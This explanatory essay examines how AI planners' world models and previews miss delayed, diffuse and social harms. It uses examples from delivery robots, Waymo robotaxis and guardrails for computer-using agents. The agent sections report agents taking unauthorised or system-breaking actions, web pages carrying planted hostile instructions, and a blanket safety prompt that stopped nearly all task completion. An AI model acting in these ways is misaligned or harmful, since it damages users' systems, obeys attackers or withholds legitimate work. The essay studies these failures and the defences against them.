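# Delayed, diffuse and social harms that a planner's world model leaves out

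## What a world model predicts and what a reviewer sees

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to a given action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and test actions on it before acting. Engineers now train neural networks to do something similar, using video, sensor recordings and logs of actions and their results. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use these networks to choose actions.

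A developer can show the predicted outcome of an action to a reviewer, either a person or a model standing in for one, and ask for approval before the machine moves. This can work well. Bariach's *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* describes a test in which Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to simulate robots at work. The simulations exposed dangerous behaviour, such as a robot closing a laptop on scissors left on the keyboard. That damage is quick, physical and easy to see in the video. Many other harms are slower or more thinly spread, or consist of changes in people's habits, and it is much less clear that a reviewer would find them in a prediction.

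### From a state to a preview

Suppose a robot delivers groceries to a house on a narrow pavement. Between the sensors and the reviewer there are five stages.

1. The state, $s$, is the set of quantities with which the model describes the situation at one moment: the robot's position and speed, the kerb, the walls, the people nearby, whether the groceries are still on board. If a quantity is missing from the state, and nobody could compute it from the state, the model cannot predict it.
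2. The learned prediction, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
3. A rollout applies that prediction $H$ times along a proposed course of action and yields a chain of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$. $H$ is the horizon, here perhaps 60 steps of one second.
4. A score adds up the rewards along the rollout. The operator might set +10 for a delivery and −0.01 for each second on the way. The planner, the part of the software that compares actions, scores several courses (stop by the door, stop in the loading bay round the corner) and picks the highest.
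5. The preview is whatever the reviewer gets to see of the winning rollout: a video, a drawn path, a number or a text.

In this case the preview is a short video. The robot rolls up and stops by the door, and a resident takes the bag. Every frame may be accurate. But the robot will stand there at the same hour every day, leaving a gap too narrow for a wheelchair. The video doesn't show this repetition, or the street's wheelchair users turning back to the last dropped kerb and going round by the road.

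Some agents have a world model but no planner in this sense. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent built to play the video game Minecraft. It practises inside its world model beforehand, then acts on what it has learned without running a rollout for each decision. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a game-playing program that does plan, searching through possible sequences of moves inside its learned model before each move. To give a reviewer a preview for an agent like Dreamer 4, someone would have to run the world model forward on the agent's choices as a separate job.

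### Delayed, diffuse and social harm

Delayed harm appears after the prediction horizon, so the same detour counts as delayed harm for a one-minute rollout but not for a one-week rollout. Diffuse harm consists of many effects, each too small to notice in a single action or on a single person. Social harm consists of changes in beliefs, relations, markets or institutions, and can occur without any physical event.

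A single harm can be delayed, diffuse and social. The first wheelchair user reaches the robot twenty minutes after the rollout stops. Her detour takes forty seconds, which is hardly worth a complaint. But if twelve people make that detour on 300 days a year, they lose 40 hours between them. After some months, two of the twelve have stopped going to the corner shop, and their neighbours now see a blocked pavement as normal. These people are third parties who neither use nor operate the robot, so the company's sales and ratings don't reflect their experience.

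The three kinds of harm need different remedies. A longer rollout helps with delayed harms, and adding up effects over many deliveries helps with diffuse ones. Neither captures a change in what the neighbours consider normal unless the model's state includes people's beliefs or a proxy for them.

### What must hold for a harm to be visible

A reviewer can see a harm in a preview only if four conditions hold together.

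1. The state condition: it is possible to compute the harm from the predicted states.
2. The horizon condition: the harm falls within the horizon.
3. The error condition: the difference between the action and the baseline (the alternative, such as doing nothing or acting as before) exceeds the prediction error.
4. The display condition: the preview shows the harm in a form that the reviewer recognises as harm.

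The scissors in the laptop pass all four conditions. In the pavement case, different parts of the same harm fail at different points. The obstruction passes the state condition even with no wheelchair in sight. If the pavement is 150 centimetres wide and the robot takes up 70, the remaining 80 are too few for a wheelchair that needs 90. Any program with access to the predicted positions could do that subtraction. The daily detours are harder to work out, since they depend on who lives nearby and when they go out. The corner shop's loss of customers depends on habits that no street camera records.

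For the error condition, suppose the model's forecast of how long a passer-by takes to get down the street is typically off by two minutes. A forty-second delay is then too small to detect in a single delivery. Over 36 deliveries with independent errors, the error of the average shrinks by a factor of six, to twenty seconds, and the delay becomes detectable. But the reviewer approves deliveries one at a time. Errors with a common cause also don't average out. A model in which every pedestrian can step off the kerb will predict no detour, however many deliveries there are.

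The choice of baseline can even change whether an action counts as a harm or an improvement. The robot by the door does harm if the alternative is the loading bay, but it is an improvement if the alternative is a courier's van parked across the whole pavement. A reviewer who sees a video of only one course of action has to supply the comparison.

The 80-centimetre gap may be plainly visible in the video, and a reviewer who uses a wheelchair would probably spot it at once, but another reviewer might see only a tidy delivery. A line of text reading "blocks wheelchair access" would help reviewers notice the problem more than a sharper picture would. Language models can write such predictions, though with difficulties of their own. Zhang and colleagues warn of a "visual plausibility trap", in which a convincing picture hides wrong physics. The pavement video has a different fault, since a reviewer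 can miss the blocked access even when the physics is perfect.

### Why learned states drop information

The people who design a world model choose what it learns to predict, and this choice largely settles the state condition. A model that learns only to predict reward need keep nothing else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this exact. Much of planning rests on one repeated calculation, the Bellman update. Take a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, and replace the number for state $s$ by the expected immediate reward plus the discounted number for the next state:

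$$T v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, A) + g\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) picks, $S'$ is the next state the model predicts, and $g$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and every function in those sets. A planner that uses only policies and functions from these sets will do equally well with either model.

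The robot's state could include the number of people stuck behind it. The operator's reward does not depend on this number. If the functions the planner uses don't depend on it either, and the people stuck never affect the robot's own progress, then a model that always sets the number to zero gives the same Bellman updates as the accurate one. The planner does just as well with this simpler model, but a preview made from it shows no one stuck behind the robot.

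Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a network of limited size should use its capacity for what planning needs. They also proved that adding policies and functions leaves fewer models equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model remains. For a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible models with dimension at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$. With 100 states, four actions, four policies and ten functions, the bound is 36,000, compared with 39,600 when there are no requirements. So a model can meet the requirements for all ten functions and still be wrong about most of what happens. Adding a function that counts the people held up would rule out the model with the empty pavement, but someone has to think of adding it.

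AlphaZero searched through real board positions, using the rules of the game (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its successor, MuZero, was given no rules for its search and relied on a learned model instead. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained that model to predict reward, value and the move to play. They did not require its hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. A person can look at a board position in AlphaZero's search and judge it, whereas the corresponding object in MuZero is an array of numbers.

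A model that doesn't need to keep anything else may still do so, though, and in games, hidden states have been made viewable with fairly little harm to play. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures, to MuZero models for five games. The models with a decoder played slightly better at the two board games, with mixed results on Atari video games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports a similar experiment. Training MuZero to predict observations as well made the model slightly more accurate and left its behaviour much the same.

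*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested the Dreamer agent that preceded Dreamer 4 by switching off one training signal at a time. It found that the agent relied mainly on reconstructing what it observes, and less on reward. Dreamer 4 also learns to compress and restore video frames, so Hafner and colleagues could turn its imagined sequences into video. A state learned this way is likely to retain a person on the pavement whether or not that person affects the reward, but it still contains only what the camera saw.

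A third group of researchers wants to drop detail on purpose. Yann LeCun, who proposed a design of this kind in 2022, argues that a model should predict in an abstract space rather than in pixels. Bariach quotes his verdict that pixel prediction for planning is "doomed to failure" and explains that much of a scene is unpredictable, so predicting it in pixels wastes effort on irrelevant detail. A person can foresee that a dropped cup will break without picturing each shard. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company based on this idea, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), and by July 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted it among the firms leading the field.

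Whether this helps or hurts the wheelchair users depends on what the model is trained to treat as irrelevant. "No wheelchair can pass here" is an abstract fact, and an abstract state could represent it more directly than a million pixels do. Bariach sees no reason in principle why such models couldn't capture social dynamics too, although current work concentrates on physical ones. But Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that safety constraints and operating assumptions often remain outside the model. Even if an abstract state did contain the harm, a reviewer would need a decoder or a sentence describing the harm to see it.

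### How far ahead the prediction runs

Video models have short horizons. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which turns a text prompt into a scene one can walk through, stayed consistent for "a few minutes" at 24 frames a second and had a visual memory of about one minute. They note that inaccuracies tend to accumulate when a model generates a world frame by frame. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced its successor in October 2026. Genie 4 is more realistic but does not run longer. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction and lists complex interactions among several independent agents as an open research problem. A busy pavement would therefore be hard to simulate. Dreamer 4 keeps its Minecraft scenes consistent over 9.6 seconds, against 0.8 to 1.6 seconds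 of context for the earlier Minecraft models that Hafner and colleagues compared it with.

Discounting separately limits how much later events count. A planner usually multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $g^k$. The weights $1 + g + g^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-g)$, which is called the effective horizon, for example in *POMRL* (2022), a study of learning to plan. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) compares discounting by $g$ to expecting the whole process to break down with probability $1-g$ at every step. Such a process lasts $1/(1-g)$ steps on average.

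Hafner and colleagues set $g = 0.997$ for Dreamer 4, so the effective horizon is $1/0.003$, or about 333 steps. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so this is about 17 seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less and less. A reward keeps 37% of its weight at the horizon, 2.7% after a minute, and less than $10^{-2000}$ of it after a day. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a stricter measure, the point beyond which only half of the total weight remains, which gives a horizon of 231 steps, or under 12 seconds.

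A small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can change a decision. One branch of a fork brings rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is $50g - 50g^2$. With $g = 0.5$, that is 12.5. With $g = 0.997$, the same rewards are worth only 0.15, because the loss cancels nearly all of the gain.

Longer time steps are a more promising way to extend the planner's horizon than raising $g$. At 20 steps a second, reaching a day ahead would require a $g$ of about 0.9999994, and a model that drifts within minutes can't predict anything reliably at that range. *POMRL* finds that with little data, the best planning horizon is shorter than the one over which the results will eventually count, because the model's errors have more effect over a long horizon. With one step per day, a $g$ of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of eleven months. But such a model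 would have to describe the street by daily quantities, such as how many people got past, and could no longer show the robot's path.

### Later rewards without later events

Planners have a way to look past the end of a rollout, and it does little for the reviewer. MuZero and Dreamer 4 both learn a value estimate: a number $v(s)$ for the discounted sum of all rewards still to come from state $s$. The full score of a rollout is then

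$$r_1 + g\,r_2 + \dots + g^{H-1} r_H + g^H v(s_H)$$

and the last term stands for everything after step $H$. In Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues used no discount and gave a reward only for the final result, the value is in effect a forecast of who will win, perhaps a hundred moves beyond the last position in the search. It comes without those hundred moves.

Hafner and colleagues also added a value estimate to Dreamer 4 so that the agent could pursue rewards beyond its imagined sequences. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of hour-long games, but a fixed series of prompts led it through the intermediate tasks, so it did not have to rely on the value estimate alone over the full 20 minutes.

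The delivery robot's value estimate covers only what the operator rewards or penalizes. If the operator doesn't penalize the detours that wheelchair users make, $v$ omits them however far ahead it reaches. If the operator subtracts points for complaints, and discounts future rewards slowly enough that a complaint next month still counts, the value of standing by the door may drop from 9 to 6 and the planner may choose the loading bay. That is a better decision, and the wheelchair users benefit from it. But a reviewer comparing the two previews sees a parked robot with a 6 beside it, and can't tell whether the 6 reflects complaints, a flat battery or a stolen bag.

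## Robotaxis and their effects beyond the street scene

Robotaxis share the road with many people who neither ride in them nor operate them. They raise the same problem as delivery robots, on a larger scale. For Waymo's robotaxis, there is both a detailed world model and several years of public mileage data.

### What the Waymo World Model generates

In February 2026 Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes. Waymo built it by further training Genie 3 to produce camera images together with lidar data, a cloud of points that records how far away each surface is. Genie 3 had been trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo wanted to use that knowledge for situations its own cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

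Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can use driving inputs to send the car on a different course from the recorded drive, and the model generates what the sensors would have picked up. This lets them test, for instance, whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. They can edit the scene layout to change the road or the traffic lights and to place other road users. They can also use text to change the weather or the time of day, or to describe a whole new scene.

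Some situations take a while to unfold, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane. Waymo states that longer simulations are harder to compute and harder to keep at a stable quality. A more efficient variant of the model can run longer scenes, but the published examples are still single manoeuvres or short drives.

The Waymo World Model is used to train and test the driving software, and nobody watches its output to approve a ride before the car sets off. Some carmakers do want prediction inside the car. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, mentions a world model from the Chinese manufacturer XPENG that lets a vehicle simulate future traffic before it makes a driving decision. At Waymo, the closest thing to a reviewer would be an engineer who studies simulated drives and judges whether a new version of the software is fit for the road. That judgment applies to millions of rides,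 so effects too small to matter in one ride could matter a great deal to it.

A street simulator should handle collisions best, because a collision is over in seconds, involves objects that the sensors record, and is recognisable as harm to anyone watching. Waymo's crash record is also one of the better arguments for robotaxis. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) reports that in the company's data, its cars had many fewer crashes than human drivers and much lower insurance claims.

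Researchers at Hunter College in New York and Open Plans, an advocacy group that campaigns to reduce driving, made a tougher comparison. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compares Waymo's national record with that of New York's professional for-hire drivers, who crash much less than the city's average driver. Waymo's cars had about 67% fewer injury crashes per million miles, but their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times that of the professionals. The researchers caution that Waymo has driven too few miles to settle the question, and the comparison also mixes different cities and kinds of road. The fall in injury crashes is still a large benefit, and any account of robotaxis' effects on third parties has to include it.

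### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called the failure a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat these incidents as rare "edge cases". The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target.

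The best-known case happened in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, after a gunman shot people in the city's nightlife district. A passenger had called a Waymo car to the area. According to Waymo's account, relayed by CarPro, the car came to a blocked road, began a U-turn and yielded briefly when it met emergency vehicles. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which the car stands sideways across the street with an ambulance behind it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ambulance took another route and that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving.

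A street simulator can help with a car's failure to recognise an emergency scene. Engineers can add cones, flares and a fire engine to a generated scene and see what the car does. A simulator can also help when a car recognises the emergency but responds badly. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department describes fire engines ending up nose to nose with Waymo cars that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is usually right, and a short simulation might count it as a success. A longer simulation that also scored the fire engine's progress would reveal the mistake.

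Once the ambulance in Austin turned away, it left the view of the robotaxi's sensors. The camera images and lidar therefore don't show how much later it arrived, how badly hurt the patient was or whether another crew had got there first. Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, said that the first responders had arrived within 57 seconds, that more than 20 units had attended and that he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. But the street scene could have looked exactly the same if that ambulance had been the only one for miles.

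Waymo declined to comment on the letter when Axios asked. A month earlier, it had told CNN, which had collected reports of hundreds of incidents of various kinds, that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). The company is surely right about the fraction, but the harm to people waiting for an ambulance should be measured by the share of ambulance trips, not rides, that encounter a stopped robotaxi, and compared with the share that encounter a badly parked van.

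By mid-July NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation. On 30 July it announced a package of measures that mostly speed up the spread of driverless cars. Fischer notes that the package also opened a consultation on federal guidance, on subjects including emergency responders. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of a designated area within two minutes of a notice, for up to 72 hours. In San Francisco, city supervisor Connie Chan proposed charging companies for the cost when one of their cars impedes an emergency response.

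An exclusion zone needs no prediction from the car, because the emergency services already know where the emergency is. A charge would make the operator pay for part of the harm, and the operator could then add a penalty for it to the planner's score. That could change the car's behaviour, much as the penalty for complaints changed where the delivery robot stopped. But the charge would cover only the incidents that somebody records and attributes to a company.

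### How many trips it takes to detect one second

Morrison wrote that "every second matters" when crews answer a call. Suppose a robotaxi fleet slows a city's ambulances by one second on average, and trip times have a standard deviation of 180 seconds because distances and traffic vary. Both figures are illustrative. How many trips would a researcher have to compare, with and without the fleet, to detect that delay?

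With $n$ trips in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single trip. Researchers commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, the true difference $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 180^2}{1^2} = 518{,}400$$

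trips in each group, or more than a million altogether. A city with 100,000 ambulance trips a year would need five years of data from before the fleet arrived and five years from after. A ten-second delay would take only 5,184 trips in each group, because the number falls with the square of the effect.

A researcher could reduce the number of trips needed by adjusting for distance and time of day. If these explained three quarters of the variance, $\sigma$ would drop to 90 seconds and the requirement to 129,600 trips. But over several years hospitals close, roads change and the population grows, and any of these could shift the average by more than a second. More trips would not correct for such shifts, so the researcher would need similar districts without robotaxis for comparison, or a fleet that arrived in different places at different times.

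A model is even less likely to learn the effect from data by accident. Engineers usually train a prediction model to reduce its average error. Suppose half of the recorded trips took place with the fleet on the road. A model that accounts for the fleet perfectly would then reduce the average squared error by $\delta^2/4$, or 0.25, out of 32,400, which is less than one part in 100,000. A model that ignores robotaxis would appear just as accurate on any ordinary test, and a planner that used it would treat the delay as zero.

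An average delay of one second could mean that every ambulance loses a second in slightly heavier traffic, or that one trip in 120 loses two minutes behind a stopped car and the others lose nothing. In a city with 100,000 ambulance trips a year, the second case would mean about 830 long delays. It is probably worse for patients, but it is much easier to discover because crews notice when something blocks them. San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco, and discusses them with the companies. A log of this kind is better evidence of rare, large delays than a comparison of averages, but it would miss one-second delays because nobody would report them.

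### Miles with nobody on board

Robotaxis can add to traffic by driving empty between trips. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) measures this using reports that Waymo must file with the California Public Utilities Commission. The public versions omit a great deal, but they give monthly totals for three kinds of driving: waiting or repositioning, travelling to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles in California. They carried a passenger for about 54% of those miles, so an average trip involved roughly 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without.

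The service became more efficient as it grew. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8, and the wait between passengers had dropped to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% in mid-2025, then levelled off.

Whether these empty miles count as harm depends on the baseline. Uber and Lyft drivers also spend much of their time looking for passengers, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty, which is only slightly better than Waymo's 46%. New York's for-hire fleet drives 1.49 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.71 for Waymo in California, according to the July 2026 study by Hunter College and Open Plans. If robotaxis replaced the existing cars one for one, carrying passengers the same distance would take 14.8% more driving. The increase may be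 larger, since the empty-mile shares Abdelhalim found for Waymo in late 2025 correspond to between 1.75 and 1.82 miles.

The researchers are more concerned about parking. Waymo's cars in California are parked for an estimated 58% of the time they wait for passengers, but kerb space is much scarcer in New York. In the study's model, each 1% decrease in parked time adds 1.5% to empty miles. If these cars could park for only 33% of their waiting time, they would drive 37% more empty miles.

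Streetsblog NYC reports another scenario from the study, in which 2,000 robotaxis are added without replacing any existing taxi trips. They would add 293,800 miles of driving a day, or about 147 miles per car. Even Streetsblog, which shares a parent company with Open Plans and is critical of cars, says the extra traffic would not be massive.

Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Streetsblog that the company's empty driving was decreasing over time, and objected that its cars would not replace New York's whole for-hire fleet. Waymo had about 3,500 cars nationwide, while the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. He also pointed out that Waymo owns its cars and so has a financial reason to cut empty miles. This is a fair point, so a sensible planner for the fleet would already count those miles as a cost. But Waymo pays for the electricity and wear, not for the time bus passengers lose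 behind an empty car, so it would stop cutting empty miles when further cuts would still benefit everyone else.

The harm from empty driving is easy to miss in a simulated street scene. An empty car that drives perfectly looks like a success, and it may delay the cars behind it by only a second or two. No single trip would give anyone a reason to object, but with 3,500 cars, the 2.9 empty miles per trip become a concern for traffic planners.

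### A model that held travel demand fixed

Adding up the miles still leaves out how people respond to a new service. When travel becomes cheaper or quicker, people travel more, and some switch from buses, bicycles or walking. Economists call this induced demand. Streetsblog USA (2017) gives the example of highway engineers, who used to assume a fixed amount of traffic and build enough lanes for it, but the new lanes attracted more traffic.

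A well-known study of shared taxis shows how a good model can leave this out. In *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013) used 2011 records of about 150 million Manhattan taxi trips. They treated each trip as a point in a network and linked two trips if one taxi could serve both without delaying either passenger by more than a set limit. An algorithm then chose the set of pairs that saved the most travel time.

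With full knowledge of all requests and a five-minute limit, sharing saved 40% of total travel time. A more realistic version, which used only requests made within about a minute of each other, saved 32%. Allowing for the time taxis spend empty reduced the saving to 24%.

All these percentages refer to trips that people took in 2011. Santi and colleagues assumed that sharing would leave general traffic conditions largely unaltered. In the same paper, they named as the ultimate goal a taxi service attractive enough "to generate increased demand", perhaps with even more vehicles than before. They therefore expected demand to grow, but left that growth out of the calculation. A saving of 24% per trip disappears once the number of trips rises by 32%, because 0.76 × 1.32 is about 1.

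Carlo Ratti, one of the study's authors, later wrote in a newspaper article with John Rossant that the research had been "technically right" but "had not taken into account changes in human behavior". The article, *Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't* (2023), cites a 2018 study of Uber's shared rides, which found that for every mile of private driving the service removed, it added 2.6 miles for people who would otherwise have travelled some other way. Ratti and Rossant expected robotaxis to cause the same problem on a far greater scale.

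That figure is for one cheap service with human drivers, and it would be rash to apply it directly to robotaxis, whose effect on demand will depend on fares and on how good the buses are. Ratti still thinks the technology could help. In a newspaper piece summarised by MIT News, he argues that a city with self-driving cars could manage with far fewer vehicles than it has now. This is compatible with the figure, because fewer cars could carry today's passengers on today's trips, while cheaper travel could still add enough new trips to fill the roads.

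### What a city-level traffic model would repair

An emergency scene that a car fails to recognise can meet all four conditions for visibility if engineers think to simulate it and run the simulation long enough. The remedy is better simulated scenes, and a model of the whole city would add little.

When an ambulance reaches a patient late, the state condition fails first because the patient isn't in the scene. The horizon condition also fails if the simulation ends while the ambulance crew is still looking for another route. A traffic model that tracked ambulances across the city could predict late arrivals if it used a realistic rate of blockages from incident logs, but it would still need a separate estimate of how waiting affects patients with different injuries. The error condition would remain a problem for small delays, for the reasons shown by the half a million trips.

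Empty miles easily meet the state condition, because the operator knows whether a car is occupied and a program can count the miles. The error condition is harder to meet, because one car's effect on everyone else's journey is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. The display condition is also harder, because an empty car on a street looks harmless. A city-level model would help a good deal, since it could compare a day with 2,000 robotaxis to a day without them, under different parking rules, and report the difference in miles or minutes. If several companies used the same streets, the model would have to include all their fleets, because together they cause the congestion.

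Induced demand fails the state condition in a street scene because the scene doesn't include people deciding whether to take the bus. It also fails the horizon condition because habits take months or years to change. A city-level model fixes this only if the number of trips in it depends on fares and waiting times. Santi and colleagues' model covered Manhattan for a whole year but had no such dependence. Someone would have to estimate it from earlier changes, such as the arrival of cheap shared rides, though robotaxis may affect demand differently.

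Such a forecast could help the official who decides how many robotaxis to license, where they may wait and what to charge for empty miles. An engineer testing a U-turn controls none of these decisions.

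## Computer-using agents and warnings of delayed damage

Computer-using agents are programs built on language models that operate a computer or phone as a person would, by clicking, typing and running commands. Computers often hold audits, promises and company rules as text, none of which a street camera can record. A language model can also serve as the agent's world model by describing in a few sentences what an action will do. The description can mention things that no picture of the screen would show.

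Such previews would be useful because a finished task can hide damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised along the way, such as contacting the wrong person. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a completed task with unintended damage a "harmful success", and warns that the success may reassure the user.

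### Predictions in words

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, a planner for web agents. Before the agent clicks, a language model describes where each possible click would lead, and the planner compares the descriptions. Trying the clicks on the live website takes four to five times as much effort, and they may be impossible to undo. *R-WoM* (2025), a later system of this kind, prompts the model to "simulate the future" and to consider changes to files and network requests as well as what appears on the screen.

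Other world models draw the next screen, and *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) combines the two approaches by first describing the change and then producing the picture. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on phones. Text descriptions were more reliable in unfamiliar settings but lost layout details. Image generators that worked pixel by pixel kept more of the screen's appearance but garbled the writing on it.

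*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail for phone agents that can stop an action before the agent carries it out. It predicts the next screen, one action ahead, and describes it in words with no picture, on the grounds that safety usually depends on what an action does and not on how the result looks. It answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. In a separate test on 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe, it flagged 79.4% of the unsafe ones, and about a third of its warnings were false alarms.

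A similar model, trained to predict screens but not to judge safety, predicted the next screen almost as well (71.4%) but flagged only 51.0% of the unsafe sessions. Predicting that a tap will open the payment page is evidently easier than judging whether the agent should open it.

### How SafePred checks an action

Predicting only one step ahead can miss delayed damage. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that tries to predict further ahead. In one of its examples, an agent has to get a Python project running on a computer with the wrong version of Python. The agent proposes changing the version for the whole computer. The project would then run, but the package manager and other important services depend on the old version and would break, and the repair might require reinstalling the system. A virtual environment, which gives the project its own copy of Python,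 would avoid this damage.

SafePred handles each proposed action in five steps.

1. It collects the inputs: a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, the most recent steps (up to seven in the tests) and a list of written safety policies.
2. A language model writes a short-term prediction of what the screen will show next. In the Python case this might be a terminal reporting that the new version is ready.
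3. The model also writes a long-term summary of how the action affects the rest of the task: whether it brings the goal closer, creates obstacles or does something irreversible. The broken package manager belongs here.
4. The model compares both predictions with the policies, lists any breaches and explains them. The result is a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes something else.

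The same language model writes the predictions and reviews them, using a single prompt for both. The score measures how serious the policy breaches are, not the probability of harm. In one published case, an agent was about to type the word "password" at a prompt for the administrator's password. SafePred scored this at 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, and told the agent to let the user enter the password. An agent that kept reopening the same bookmark window also got 0.8, because repeating an action without progress breaches the policy that actions must serve the task.

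Chen and colleagues avoid long rollouts, in which a model predicts each state from the one it predicted before. Language models used for this mostly learn to predict the next state, and their descriptions become less accurate as predictions build on one another. An outside event, such as a hostile message on a web page, can also change a computer task at any point, and a chain of imagined screens would probably miss it. The long-term summary skips the screens in between. It resembles the value estimates of game-playing programs in this respect, but it is written as a sentence, so a reviewer can read the reason.

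### Three tasks out of 44

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and on WASP, a set of web tasks with hostile instructions planted in the pages. They classified 44 of the desktop tasks as long-term risks and everything else as short-term. Another language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies.

On the long-term tasks, the agent complied in 41 of 44 cases (93.2%) without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed damage rests on three tasks. The short-term gains in compliance were much larger, from 82.1% to 98.2% on the desktop and from 54.8% to 97.6% on the web. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term summary, compliance fell back to about 93%, which suggests that the summary made the difference in those three tasks. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt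 also achieved 100% compliance, but the agent then finished only one of the 44 tasks.

SafePred didn't have that drawback, but it improved task completion less than the reported figures suggest. The paper gives a completion rate of 35.0% on the long-term tasks, but this seems to be the rate for all 100 desktop tasks, copied into the wrong place (35% of 44 isn't a whole number). If the agent completed 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones (42.9%), it completed 11 of the 44 long-term ones (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail.

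For their "long-term" tasks, Chen and colleagues chose ones in which an action could make later problems harder to detect, replace the real goal with a measured score, introduce a hidden security weakness, or make it harder for people to review and correct the work. The 22 tasks, each in two versions for a total of 44, include changing file permissions, repairing a to-do list program and sending a spreadsheet. The criteria are sensible, and the paper's other main example, an agent that cleans up logs and so makes a later audit impossible, would meet two of them.

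But nobody in the test carries out the audit. The run ends when the task does, and the judge decides whether the agent breached a policy. A confidential spreadsheet sent to the wrong address could hurt the people listed in it, but the score would be the same however many people it hurt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and leave out delayed or cumulative harms. "Long-term" here means either later in the task or a breach whose consequences would come later. The test never records those consequences for outsiders or institutions.

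### Warnings that arrive late

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail specifically to predict problems. In their example, an agent sets up a computer's graphics driver for one piece of software and later plans to update the driver for another job, which would break the first setup. A guardrail has to keep track of the earlier work to detect the problem.

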